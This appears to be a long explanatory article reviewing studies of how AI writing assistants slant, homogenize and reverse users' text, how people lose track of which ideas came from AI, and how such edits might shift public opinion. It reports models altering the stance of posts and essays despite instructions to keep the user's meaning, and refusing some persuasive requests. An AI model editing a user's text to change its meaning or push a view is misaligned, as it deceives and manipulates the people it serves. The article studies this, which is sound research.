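In the social media experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked everyone who had used a slanted assistant whether its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". When the suggestions matched people's own view, only 10% noticed that they were unbalanced. When the suggestions opposed their view, 30% noticed, and more than half still called them reasonable and balanced. The results were similar in the two later experiments by Williams-Ceci and others. Science News reports that roughly three-quarters of the people with an assistant in those experiments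 called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

Only a minority of people thought the assistant had affected them. In the social media experiment, 34% of those whose view it shared agreed that it had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument, compared with about 20% of those whose view it opposed. In the later experiments, according to Dolan, most participants rejected the idea that it had influenced them. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that they tended not to notice any change in their own thinking.

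The share of people who called the suggestions balanced probably overstates how many missed the bias. Someone who found the suggestions sensible but one-sided had no good way to answer a question about whether they were "reasonable and balanced". The social media experiment also had no group with an even-handed assistant, so we can't tell how much the slant changed people's answers. If 75% of people call slanted suggestions balanced, the figure for suggestions that really are balanced could be 80% or 99%. The split by prior view relies on people's recollections of their earlier views, and the assistant had slightly shifted those recollections.

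People who deny being influenced are sometimes right. In the social media experiment, many people would have given the same survey answer without the assistant, so they were right to say that it hadn't changed their minds. The 10-point rise in favourable answers could even have come entirely from people who knew they had been influenced, since at least a fifth said so. This explanation is less plausible for the experiment on standardized testing, where the average shift was 0.45 points on a five-point scale. If 40 in 100 people had admitted being influenced and nobody else had moved, those 40 would have had to move by an average of 1.1 points each. Some of the people who denied any influence had probably shifted too.

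People also approve AI text that differs from their own in ways they say they dislike. When Röttger and colleagues asked writers why they preferred the AI version of a paragraph, 52% of the answers were that it reflected their opinion better than their own version. Yet readers judged the AI-assisted paragraphs about 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. On average, the same writers rated the idea of AI making their political views seem more extreme at only 35 out of 100, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer. They may have missed the change, or accepted it in exchange for clearer prose.

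### Why being able to refuse feels like protection

One person interviewed by Bhat and colleagues didn't think the assistant had influenced them, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Rejecting several suggestions makes a writer feel like a strict editor, but it doesn't show whether the suggestions they kept influenced them.

Another interviewee shared the assistant's critical view of social media but said they would probably have given a different reason for it if they had written alone. Checking whether they agreed with each suggestion would not have revealed this change, because they would have needed to compare their essay with one they never wrote.

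The bias is also hard to notice from individual suggestions. In the social media experiment, only 62% of the endings suggested for participants' own sentences took the assigned side, and another 19% said that social media was both good and bad. If the endings were independent, someone who saw four would have only about a 15% chance of seeing all four take the assigned side (0.62⁴). With whole-sentence suggestions, 86% of which took the assigned side, the chance would be about 55%. Even a writer who saw four suggestions on the same side might reasonably attribute the pattern to the topic or to their own opening words.

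People notice a slant more easily when they disagree with it. One interviewee who was critical of social media remarked on "how positive these suggestions seem to be" and thought the assistant had an agenda. In the survey, people whose view the assistant opposed were three times as likely to notice the imbalance. People who already lean toward the assistant's view are less likely to notice the slant, and the assistant may make them more certain or give them new reasons for what they believe.

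A third interviewee did notice, when watching the replay, that they had moved away from their original neutral position. They were comfortable with that because they could have taken the text back. But a writer who wants to take something back a week later has to remember where each part came from to know which parts to reconsider.

### How people work out where an idea came from

Psychologists distinguish memory for an idea from source memory, which is memory for where the idea came from. The leading account of source memory is the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) described in *Source Monitoring*. According to this framework, people infer a memory's source from what the memory is like, because memories don't come with labels that name their source.

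People work out where a memory came from using clues such as the time and place, sights and sounds, emotions, and traces of the thinking involved. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and concludes that they heard it on the radio. Memories of things people saw or heard tend to contain more sensory detail, while memories of their own ideas contain more traces of mental effort. Someone who remembers struggling to find an argument will usually take it to be their own.

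The writer who accepted the sentence about the Eighth Amendment has few such clues. If a friend had made the point over dinner, she might remember the friend's voice or the restaurant. But the suggestion appeared in the middle of her own sentence, on the subject she was already thinking about, and once she pressed Tab, it looked like the rest of the essay. She also had to decide whether she agreed with it, and perhaps changed a word or added an example. Her memory of the sentence could therefore include the kind of mental effort that people associate with their own ideas.

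Fluent prose may add to the confusion, because people can take ease of reading as a sign that they wrote the text themselves. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* notes that poor attention when people first encounter information harms their memory of its source more than their ability to recognise it, and that similar sources are easier to confuse. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence after a glance may later recognise it without knowing whose it was.

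People mistook one another's ideas for their own long before chatbots existed. In two studies reported in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark had participants first come up with ideas and later imagine or improve ideas they had already encountered. A week later, participants tried to recall only their own ideas. Improving other people's ideas doubled the rate at which participants claimed them as their own. The effect was the same whether they had improved an idea for their own use or for an older adult's, so personal relevance doesn't explain it. Improving an idea seems to leave a memory much like that of inventing one.

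People can mistake someone else's idea for their own even when asked directly where it came from. In a 2007 experiment by Louisa-Jayne Stark and others, summarised in *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature*, people had to identify the source of each idea, and they still claimed other people's ideas as their own after improving them. Merely imagining the ideas did not have this effect.

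### A memory test a week later

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested source memory with AI in *The AI Memory Gap*. They recruited 184 adults in the United States and Britain, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. Each person worked on eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic in the oceans or help staff spot phishing emails. Participants gave five ideas for each problem, each in a few keywords, then wrote a sentence about each idea.

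Participants did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot in a panel beside the text boxes. In the idea stage, when they had the chatbot, they could only paste its text and delete parts of it. When they worked alone, they could not paste. Every participant produced all four combinations of a human or AI idea with a human or AI sentence. For example, one participant thought of splitting up a group essay so that "each writes a paragraph", then used the chatbot to turn that idea into a full sentence.

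About six days later, the participants read their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and answered the same question about the wording. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would be about remembering their earlier work, so it's unlikely that many had kept notes.

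They were good at recognising their work. The estimated rate was about 98% for solutions they had produced entirely alone and 88% for those made with the chatbot at both stages. Remembering the source was harder, as these estimates from the researchers' statistical model show:

| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Correct about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
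| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People were worst at identifying the source of an idea when the chatbot had helped with the idea and they had written the sentence themselves. Zindulka and colleagues report that the odds of a correct answer were 95% lower in this case than for work done entirely alone. The success rate for work done alone was 92.4%, which is odds of about 12.2 to 1. Cutting those odds by 95% leaves about 0.61 to 1, or a success rate of about 38%.

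Even 38% is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. In about 62% of cases, participants went beyond losing track of the source and said that an idea from their work with the chatbot was theirs alone. The combination that caused the most errors resembles the last stage of reactive writing, when a writer personalizes a suggestion. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees said of such edits, "It's the same ideas, but just written differently."

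The test may explain part of the drop. It showed participants the sentences but not the original keywords, so they had to work out an idea's source from a sentence about it. Someone who remembered writing the sentence could easily assume that the idea was theirs too. If everyone had always assumed that the idea and the sentence had the same source, the idea column would have read about 92%, 21%, 20% and 89% from top to bottom. The real figures lie between that pattern and good memory. This also casts doubt on Zindulka and colleagues' suggestion that using AI at both stages helps people remember, because that assumption gives the right answer whenever the two sources match.

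When asked about their strategies, 58% of participants also mentioned stylistic clues such as tone, grammar or British spelling. Zindulka and colleagues reply that participants judged 80% to 90% of the sentences correctly, whereas people trying to spot AI text in other studies do little better than chance. But recognising your own writing is easier than judging a stranger's, so the comparison doesn't rule out a large contribution from style. If style did help, memory alone would be even less reliable than the table suggests.

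### Sure of the wrong answer

People's confidence barely reflected these errors. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence about an idea's source was 85 when they had done everything alone, and 80 when the idea came from work with the chatbot and they had written the sentence themselves. Accuracy had fallen by 55 percentage points, so people were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

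At the end, Zindulka and colleagues asked participants to estimate how often they had been correct. Participants were mildly overconfident, with estimates too high by an average of 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. These are relative figures, so a person who was right 70% of the time would typically have guessed about 78% for ideas and 74% for sentences. People who thought they had done well on the ideas had hardly done better than the rest (a correlation of 0.13, not statistically significant), which is a bigger problem for anyone relying on these judgements.

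When a journal, court or teacher asks someone to declare how they used AI, even an honest writer can mistakenly claim an AI's idea or credit the AI with their own. When participants had thought of an idea themselves and used the chatbot to write the sentence, they credited the chatbot with the idea in 36% of cases. Zindulka and colleagues conclude that declarations shouldn't depend on memory, and recommend tools that record who contributed what.

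Mor Naaman, a Cornell information scientist who worked on all three opinion experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before using AI so that he knows the idea started with him. The notes may be the most useful part of that habit, because without them he would rely on the kind of memory that failed more than a third of the time in the experiment.

### Does forgetting the source change people's views?

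The memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues is evidence that people forget which ideas came from an AI, but not that they accept the AI's arguments or end up believing them. The researchers chose problems that were unlikely to stir emotions or strong opinions, and they didn't measure anyone's attitudes. A person can wrongly remember inventing a scheme for collecting ocean plastic without thinking any better of the scheme.

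The chatbot in Zindulka and colleagues' study also sat in a side panel, and participants had to ask it for help. Inline suggestions could be harder to trace because they appear inside the person's own sentence. When someone types the first half of a sentence and accepts the second, there may be no correct answer to who wrote it. But an unwanted suggestion interrupts the writer, which might make it more memorable than a chatbot's answer. The researchers say that other interfaces could give different results.

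Timing is another reason to treat the findings separately. The opinion experiments measured attitudes soon after people finished writing, when many probably still knew which points had come from the assistant. In the interviews, also held straight after the writing, one person said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own. The replay helped them remember, but they clearly didn't regard those topics as their own ideas. Forgetting the source is therefore unlikely to explain much of the immediate shift in attitudes, though it could have more effect on how long a shift lasts.

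To find out, researchers could ask people to write with a slanted assistant and invite them back a week later. Half, chosen at random, would reread their essay with the AI's words highlighted, and the other half would reread it without highlighting. Everyone would then state their view. Because the groups were random, any difference in their attitudes would come from the reminder and not from differences in people's memories.

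Highlighting the AI's sentences could weaken or strengthen their influence. People who had distrusted the assistant might have become more open to its arguments after forgetting where they came from, so a reminder would make them more sceptical again. If self-perception theory is right, people who mistook the AI's sentences for their own would also have treated them as evidence of what they believe, and the highlighting would weaken that evidence. But most participants in the social media experiment thought the assistant was knowledgeable. Someone who accepted an argument because it seemed to come from an expert system could find it more convincing when reminded of the source.

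## Do ordinary assistants slant what users write?

In the opinion experiments, the researchers told the assistant which side to take. Most people use an ordinary assistant, which has no such instruction. If ordinary assistants followed each user's own views, they would have little slant to pass on, and the experiments would mainly be a warning about what a company or government could do on purpose.

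Several teams have compared what people write themselves with what unmodified models draft, edit or complete. They measured the texts, or the impressions readers formed of the writers, but not whether the writers' beliefs changed. These studies can show that everyday tools produce slanted text. The evidence that slanted text changes the writer's mind still comes from experiments with deliberately biased assistants.

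### Sounding surer and better educated

In the largest of these studies, their main experiment, Röttger and colleagues gave each of 1,501 writers three political proposals, such as making Covid-19 vaccination compulsory, drawn at random from a list of 100, balanced between left and right. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o wrote the AI paragraphs, with no instruction to favour a side. Another 10,017 people then rated the writers' own paragraphs and the AI versions, including any edits, on 29 attributes ranging from clarity and anger to the writer's likely income. The researchers did not tell these readers that AI might be involved.

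The main comparison leaves out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, since they would probably not have used the AI's. In the rest, AI assistance changed readers' impressions of the writers on all 29 attributes. On a 100-point scale, writers seemed 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points more extreme and 0.8 points less open to changing their views. They also seemed friendlier, more optimistic and less angry.

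AI assistance also made writers seem more privileged to readers. The odds that a reader placed the writer in a higher education bracket were 5.3 times as high with AI, and the odds for a higher income bracket were 4.4 times as high. If half of readers would place a writer above a certain education level without AI, about 84 in 100 would do so with it.

Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred 63% of them to their own, about half the time because they thought the AI version reflected their opinion better. But when Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers had reported about themselves, they found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. This is evidence against the idea that the AI text was more faithful and that clumsy writing had made people seem less sure than they were.

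AI can make writing sound more extreme without slanting it to one side. If it makes both supporters and opponents of compulsory vaccination sound more certain, for example, it exaggerates their disagreement but favours neither. An average across 100 politically balanced proposals can't show whether the models also slanted writing on particular issues.

Writing the whole text first reduced the distortion but didn't remove it. Across the 20 attributes with a 100-point scale, impressions shifted by an average of 10.5 points when the model was given only the writer's numerical rating. The shift was 6.0 points when the model was asked to "improve" a complete paragraph and 4.8 when it was asked to "rewrite" one. The three models differed little, with average shifts of 8.6 to 8.8 points.

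Peer reviewers for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, had good reason to check AI text carefully, because the conference banned AI-written reviews and senior researchers could see each reviewer's name. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of about 9,000 papers that each had one review by a person and one that detection software attributed to AI. The AI reviews gave slightly higher scores on average (4.43, compared with 4.13). They were also more than twice as likely to comment on reproducibility, while human reviewers paid more attention to clarity and relevance. Reviewers who hand over the job may be more lenient or less interested to begin with, so the model may not be responsible for the whole difference in scores.

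### Edits that favour one side

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether models slant particular issues by having nine models edit or write social media posts about 13 contested topics, including abortion, feminism and gun control. No human writers took part. In one task, the models received real Twitter posts with requests such as "Improve the following post". In the other, they turned single-sentence arguments from the internet into posts. The models had a standing instruction to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning".

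The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They used five programs that convert a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts have similar numbers. For each topic, they averaged the embeddings of human texts labelled "in favour" and, separately, those labelled "against". A new text scored higher the closer it was to the "in favour" average. They then combined the scores from the five programs, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. The combined score put about 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the arguments on the correct side.

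The bias of an edit is the text's score after editing minus its score before. One post with a feminist hashtag said that trying to make the world better for everyone "makes me ugly", and scored 0.704. After a Llama model from Meta edited it, the post said that speaking up for equality "makes me unapologetically beautiful", and scored 0.965, a bias of 0.261.

The score measures the programs' confidence that a text is in favour, so stating a supportive opinion more clearly can also raise it. But clearer writing should lower the scores of opposing posts, and Google's Gemma 3 12B raised the scores of most posts on feminism, although half of them opposed it. All nine models introduced biases of this kind, except in a few combinations of model and topic.

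These averages leave out posts that changed sides altogether, because Tsirtsis and colleagues assumed that users would be unlikely to publish them. They counted those posts separately. The table gives the rates for Gemma and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the only closed model of the nine:

| Topic | Gemma: in favour to against | Gemma: against to in favour | Luna: in favour to against | Luna: against to in favour |
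|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Abortion (Twitter posts) | 1.7% | 16.6% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

On most topics, nearly all the reversals ran in one direction. Luna produced fewer than Gemma, but it still turned almost one in five posts against feminism into posts that the programs classed as supporting it. Some reversals came from missed sarcasm. One post mocked worries about melting ice and included a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, but another model rewrote it as an earnest call for climate action. Other reversals may be scoring errors, because the programs were right only about 82% of the time on feminism and 83% on gun control.

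A party label doesn't describe these biases very well. Many of them match liberal positions in the United States, such as support for gun control and opposition to the death penalty. But Gemma tended to make posts more favourable to both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, and it moved posts against atheism.

The bias against atheism is surprising, because the same models gave favourable answers when Tsirtsis and colleagues asked them for a statement about it. The bias may arise because the models soften hostile language. Atheist posts on Twitter often mock religion, and an edit that removes the mockery can also remove the atheism. For example, Gemma turned a post saying that Jesus "wasn't real" into one that began "Jesus' story continues to inspire and challenge us today", and the score fell from 0.757 to 0.108. Softening would also fit the friendlier, less angry tone that British readers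 noticed, but it doesn't explain why arguments against gun control so often became arguments for it.

### Slant or obedience?

A model that writes a one-sided text may only be doing what the user asked. This complicates the more common test for slant, which is to request new texts on many issues and see which side they take. *IssueBench* (2025) does this on a large scale, combining 212 political issues, each worded in three ways, with 3,916 templates based on real requests for writing help. It uses the resulting 2,490,576 prompts to test eight models for issue bias, meaning a consistent tendency to take a particular stance on an issue.

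*Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) objects that when the user asks for a one-sided text, such tests mostly measure whether the model follows instructions. In the same study, GPT-5.4 mini also moved towards the user's position in tasks other than writing. But it leaned a particular way on each of six topics whatever the user's stance, and consistently opposed whichever side had started a military operation.

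The audit of social media posts largely avoids this problem because it compares each edit with the user's own text. The models were told to keep the meaning, so a model that followed this instruction perfectly would show no bias. The models therefore added the bias that the audit measured.

Refusals can also create a slant. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the Swedish election, notes that a system may agree to discuss a policy but refuse to write a short persuasive post about it, which limits the kinds of text its users can produce. Eight of the nine models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested refused fewer than 2% of requests to improve a post, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused about 9%. The researchers excluded refusals from their analysis, so their figures don't include any slant from refusing one side more often.

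### Western suggestions for Indian writers

These audits and the British study involved drafting and rewriting, whereas the opinion experiments used inline suggestions. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested ordinary inline suggestions with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each person wrote three short texts in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and a fourth asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote without AI, and 65 received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

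The model favoured Western culture without being told to. The researchers tried adding the instruction "Give American suggestions", but saw the same pattern with and without it, so they left it out. The first food suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The model adapted once the writer had typed enough Indian context.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how similar the Indian and American texts were by comparing their embeddings. The average similarity, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.48 when both groups wrote without suggestions and 0.54 when both had them (d = 0.44). To see which group's writing shifted more, they compared the texts each group wrote with suggestions to the other group's unaided texts. The Indian texts moved further towards the Americans' unaided writing (d = 0.22) than the American texts did towards the Indians'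 (d = 0.12).

The direction of the change is less certain than the change itself. Both effects are small, and the statistical tests treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although they come from only 118 people and each essay appears in many pairs. The essays give more concrete evidence. One Indian participant who wrote alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, honouring cows and lighting earthen lamps. An essay written with suggestions also mentioned lamps and fireworks but not worship, and much of the AI's text was about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". Essays on biryani lost details such as the Malabar style of cooking and gained phrases such as "rich flavors and spices".

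The second Diwali essay may be entirely true, but it could describe many other festivals. As in the experiment with people introducing themselves to guests, the suggestions affected which true things people chose to say.

The change went beyond dishes and festivals. A program trained to tell Indian from American writers was right 83% of the time on leave requests written without suggestions, but only 60% of the time on those written with them. Correcting the Indian writers' grammar can't explain this, because their grammatical errors fell no more than the Americans' did.

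It is less clear whether the suggestions changed what people said they liked. No Indian participant chose sushi when writing alone, but it appeared in three essays written with AI. The share choosing Christmas hardly changed, from three of 24 people to five of 36. None of the four tasks concerned a contested question, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary inline suggestions slant political writing in the same way.

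### Writing that becomes more alike

Suggestions also made texts more similar within each country, an effect researchers call homogenization. This can happen with or without a slant, which is a shift in the average text. For example, if AI made timid writers bolder and bold writers more timid, their texts would become more alike even if the average stayed the same.

In the British study, AI-assisted writers seemed more confident on average, and readers' ratings of their confidence also varied less, with a standard deviation of 20.5 instead of 24.1. Writers whose own paragraphs had seemed least confident gained the most, with gains of 18.3 points at the 10th percentile and 2.6 at the 90th. Part of that contrast is probably chance, because some paragraphs with very low ratings happened to get harsh readers and would have scored higher with others. But this wouldn't explain the smaller overall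 spread. Röttger and colleagues found that variety fell significantly on 22 of the 29 attributes.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied style instead of readers' impressions. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science texts from before the release of ChatGPT, and measured how much the texts varied in writing complexity. The variance usually fell, and the statistically significant reductions ranged from 21% to 50%. But when Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of the computer science texts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111.

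These models are now old, but Sourati and colleagues also looked for the same change in published writing. They analysed more than 770,000 stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, most from 2018 to 2024. Variety in complexity declined in all three after ChatGPT appeared. For stories and abstracts, the share of texts that seemed AI-written also predicted later declines.

This evidence is weaker than that from the controlled test. Variety in the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT. In local news, much of the drop coincided with ChatGPT's launch, when few journalists could have been using it, and AI use did not significantly predict the decline. Changes in who was publishing or how editors worked could also have contributed.

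### More opinionated or more neutral?

The British readers found AI-assisted writers more opinionated, but an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues seems to show the opposite. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and 55 to a group that could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. In the second group, 28 people either didn't use it or used it only a little, for example to look up information, while the other 27 relied on it to write much of the essay.

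GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 essays were neutral without AI, about 51 in 100 would be neutral with heavy use. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote without AI were with theirs.

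The difference between the two tasks may explain the contradiction. In the British study, the model always received the writer's position, as a rating, bullet points or a full paragraph. In the American study, participants could give the model the question without saying what they thought. A model may write a forceful answer when it is told what to argue and a more balanced one otherwise.

The studies also measured different things. British readers rated how extreme and confident each writer seemed, whereas GPT-4o only put each essay into one of three categories. An essay arguing that money brings happiness only up to a point could count as neutral, yet readers might find its author very sure of that view.

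The result on neutral essays is also less secure than the British one. Abdulhai and colleagues assigned access to the AI at random, but participants decided how much to use it. People without a firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, and might have written something neutral without it. The British study compared two paragraphs by the same person on the same proposal, so differences between people can't explain the gap.

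A direct test would be to give one model the same question with and without the writer's position and have the same readers judge both texts. If the task explains the conflict, the model should produce neutral text only when the prompt leaves out the writer's position.

### Does the meaning survive?

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that AI editing alters meaning, while Sourati and colleagues conclude that it retains the core content. Abdulhai's team based its conclusion partly on 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021. Each student had revised a first draft after feedback from an expert. The team gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, then compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

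The models changed the essays more than the students did and moved them in a shared direction, even when told to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar. The students' own changes were small and moved their essays in many different directions. In one draft, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, reversed the comparison to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also removed the "perhaps" and added a hope of reaping the technology's advantages. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which the reversed comparison no longer supports.

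To measure how much content survived polishing, Sourati and colleagues compared embeddings of each text before and after. In 87% of cases, the similarity was above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. Similarity was high for several kinds of text, so the difference between stories and arguments is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement.

The measures explain more of it. A similarity score summarises a whole text, so an edit that reverses one crucial comparison can still score very highly if it keeps the topic, the examples and most of the words. A score of 0.95 is also hard to interpret without knowing how high two unrelated stories would score.

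Abdulhai and colleagues' method has the opposite weakness. They plotted the essays in two dimensions, chosen to show the largest differences between the texts, so a consistent shift stands out even if much of the content stays the same. Embeddings also respond to tone and vocabulary, and the models changed both. Even when making "minimal" edits, the models cut pronoun use by 31% to 56%. Some of the movement in the plots is therefore a change of style. The plainest evidence that claims changed comes from individual examples, which can't show how often this happens. The audit of social media posts does give rates of reversal, but only for short posts and arguments.

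Both conclusions can be true of the same edit, because a text can keep its subject and most of its facts while losing a qualification or changing its verdict. The research on polishing hints at this. Sourati and colleagues trained programs on the original texts to guess an author's political party. After AI rewriting, the programs labelled more authors as Democrats, including some who were Republicans. The programs rely on wording as well as opinions, so this doesn't prove that the rewritten texts argued for different policies. But it shows that a rewrite can score as very similar to the original and still change how the author comes across politically.

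## Can small shifts add up to a change in public opinion?

An edit that makes one post a little more favourable to gun control has almost no effect on public opinion. But people read one another's posts, form views partly from them, and then write their own. If one tool edits many of those posts in the same direction, its bias could reach people who have never used it. Tsirtsis and colleagues, who measured how AI models slant posts on abortion, feminism and other topics, used a mathematical model to estimate how much this might change public opinion.

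### A model of edited opinions

Their starting point is a model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Other researchers have since compared it with experiments and real events, including book club discussions and the negotiation of the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Each person in the model starts with an innate opinion on some question, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In each round, they read what their neighbours in the network have written and form a new opinion by averaging their neighbours' opinions with their own innate one. The weight they give to their innate opinion is their stubbornness, λ. Someone with a stubbornness of 0.3 gives 30% of the weight to their innate opinion and 70% to their neighbours' opinions.

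Tsirtsis and colleagues put an AI between the writer and the reader. A neighbour j holds the opinion xⱼ, but readers see a post that expresses the opinion yⱼ = f(xⱼ), where f describes how the AI changes opinions. Person i then forms a new opinion as follows:

xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t)

Here t is the round number, xᵢ(0) is person i's innate opinion, and Wᵢⱼ is neighbour j's share of the influence on person i. The shares of influence on each person add up to 1.

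Suppose a person with an innate opinion of 0.4 and a stubbornness of 0.3 has neighbours whose average opinion is 0.6. Without AI, the person's new opinion is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. If AI raises the average opinion in the neighbours' posts to 0.62, the new opinion is 0.554. The person's opinion moves 0.014 further, even though they didn't use the AI and may not know that anyone else did.

To get exact results, Tsirtsis and colleagues assume that the AI follows a simple linear rule:

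f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v

The number v is the neutral point, the one opinion that the AI leaves unchanged. The AI moves every other opinion towards v, and the closer m is to 0, the further it moves them. With m = 0.8 and v = 0.7, for example, an opinion of 0.5 becomes 0.54 and one of 0.9 becomes 0.86. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare this to giving everyone an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes.

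The one-off bias is the average change if the AI edited a population's innate opinions just once. It equals (1 − m)(v − x̄), where x̄ is the average innate opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the population's average opinion shifts by:

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × the one-off bias

This result holds if the AI edits everyone's posts by the linear rule, everyone is equally stubborn, and everyone has the same total influence on others. The last condition fits a group of friends who affect one another equally, but not a network in which celebrities have millions of followers. It makes the average opinion people read equal the average opinion people post. Under these conditions, the average would not change without the AI, so the AI accounts for the whole shift.

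Take a population with an average innate opinion of 0.5 and a stubbornness of 0.3, and an AI with m = 0.8 and v = 0.7. The one-off bias is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The multiplier is 0.7/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.7/0.44, or about 1.59, so the average opinion eventually rises by about 0.064, to 0.564:

| Round | Average opinion people hold | Average opinion in their edited posts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.540 |
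| 1 | 0.528 | 0.562 |
| 2 | 0.544 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 0.552 | 0.582 |
| Long run | 0.564 | 0.591 |

The bias builds up because people begin each round with slightly more favourable opinions, and the AI then makes their posts more favourable still. It levels off because everyone always gives their innate opinion 30% of the weight. After one round, opinions have moved by only 0.028. This is less than the one-off bias, which measures the change in the posts, because readers adopt only part of that change. In the long run, the posts remain more favourable than the people who write them, so anyone judging public opinion by the posts would overestimate how much it had changed.

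In this model, a network amplifies the bias (a multiplier above 1) only when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. If m is 0.8, stubbornness (λ) must be below about 0.44. Because m is always less than 1, amplification is impossible if people give at least half the weight to their innate opinions. With a stubbornness of 0.5, the population in the example would move by only 0.033.

The linear rule also doesn't account for the way real AI edits often make opinions look more extreme. It always brings opinions closer together, since it shrinks the distance between any two to m times its original size. But British readers found AI-assisted writers more extreme, and models made some mildly favourable posts strongly favourable.

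### Simulations on real networks

For a more realistic version, Tsirtsis and colleagues fitted a curve to the before-and-after scores they had measured for Gemma 3 12B's edits on each topic, so f no longer had to be a straight line. They then simulated how opinions would spread through real networks from Twitter (81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower links), Facebook and Google Plus. They generated the users' opinions and stubbornness at random.

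In each simulation, every user had an innate opinion near 0.25 or 0.75 and a stubbornness close to a chosen average. The AI edited all posts from a fixed share of users and none from the rest. Each simulation ran for 100 rounds, and the researchers repeated it 20 times with different random draws.

In one set of simulations about abortion, 40% of users leaned in favour and 60% against, with an average stubbornness of 0.3. Without AI, the average opinion stayed on the "against" side. As the share of AI users rose, the average became more favourable, the direction of Gemma's editing bias. Across topics, a stronger editing bias tended to go with a larger long-run shift. The Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results. Some individual opinions in the Twitter and Google Plus networks never settled, although the average opinion did.

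Tsirtsis and colleagues then varied users' stubbornness and the initial balance of opinion, comparing a network where 60% of users had the AI with one where nobody did. On the topic of abortion, the largest shift in average opinion on the Twitter network was 8.9 times the one-off bias. Shifts were larger when users were less stubborn, and largest when the two sides were almost equal in number and the AI favoured the smaller one.

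The figure of 8.9 is the maximum across many combinations, so it's a poor guide to a typical network. It is also a ratio, which can be large even when the shift is modest. If the one-off bias were 0.01, the amplified shift would be 0.089. In the linear model, a multiplier of 8.9 would require a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less, meaning that people gave roughly nine-tenths of the weight to others. That limit doesn't strictly apply to the simulations, because they use curves, but it suggests that only a very easily influenced population would show such strong amplification.

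### How realistic are the assumptions?

In these simulations, 60% of users have the AI, and they use it for every post. In YouGov's survey, only 16% of American adults used AI at least weekly to help them write, and those people presumably also write a lot without it. If the AI in the worked example edited 16% of posts, spread evenly across the network, average opinion would rise by about 0.014 instead of 0.064. A tool can also disappear, as LinkedIn's editing button did in July 2026.

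Tsirtsis and colleagues also tried a version in which people use the AI less as their opinions become stronger, and become less stubborn as the posts they read move away from their innate opinion. They report that average opinion moved further in the AI's direction when strong opinions reduced AI use more, and less far when stubbornness weakened more easily. Both results are puzzling, because the first involves less AI editing and the second involves more social influence, which increased the shift in the main simulations. Until someone explains them, this version adds little support for the idea that small shifts add up.

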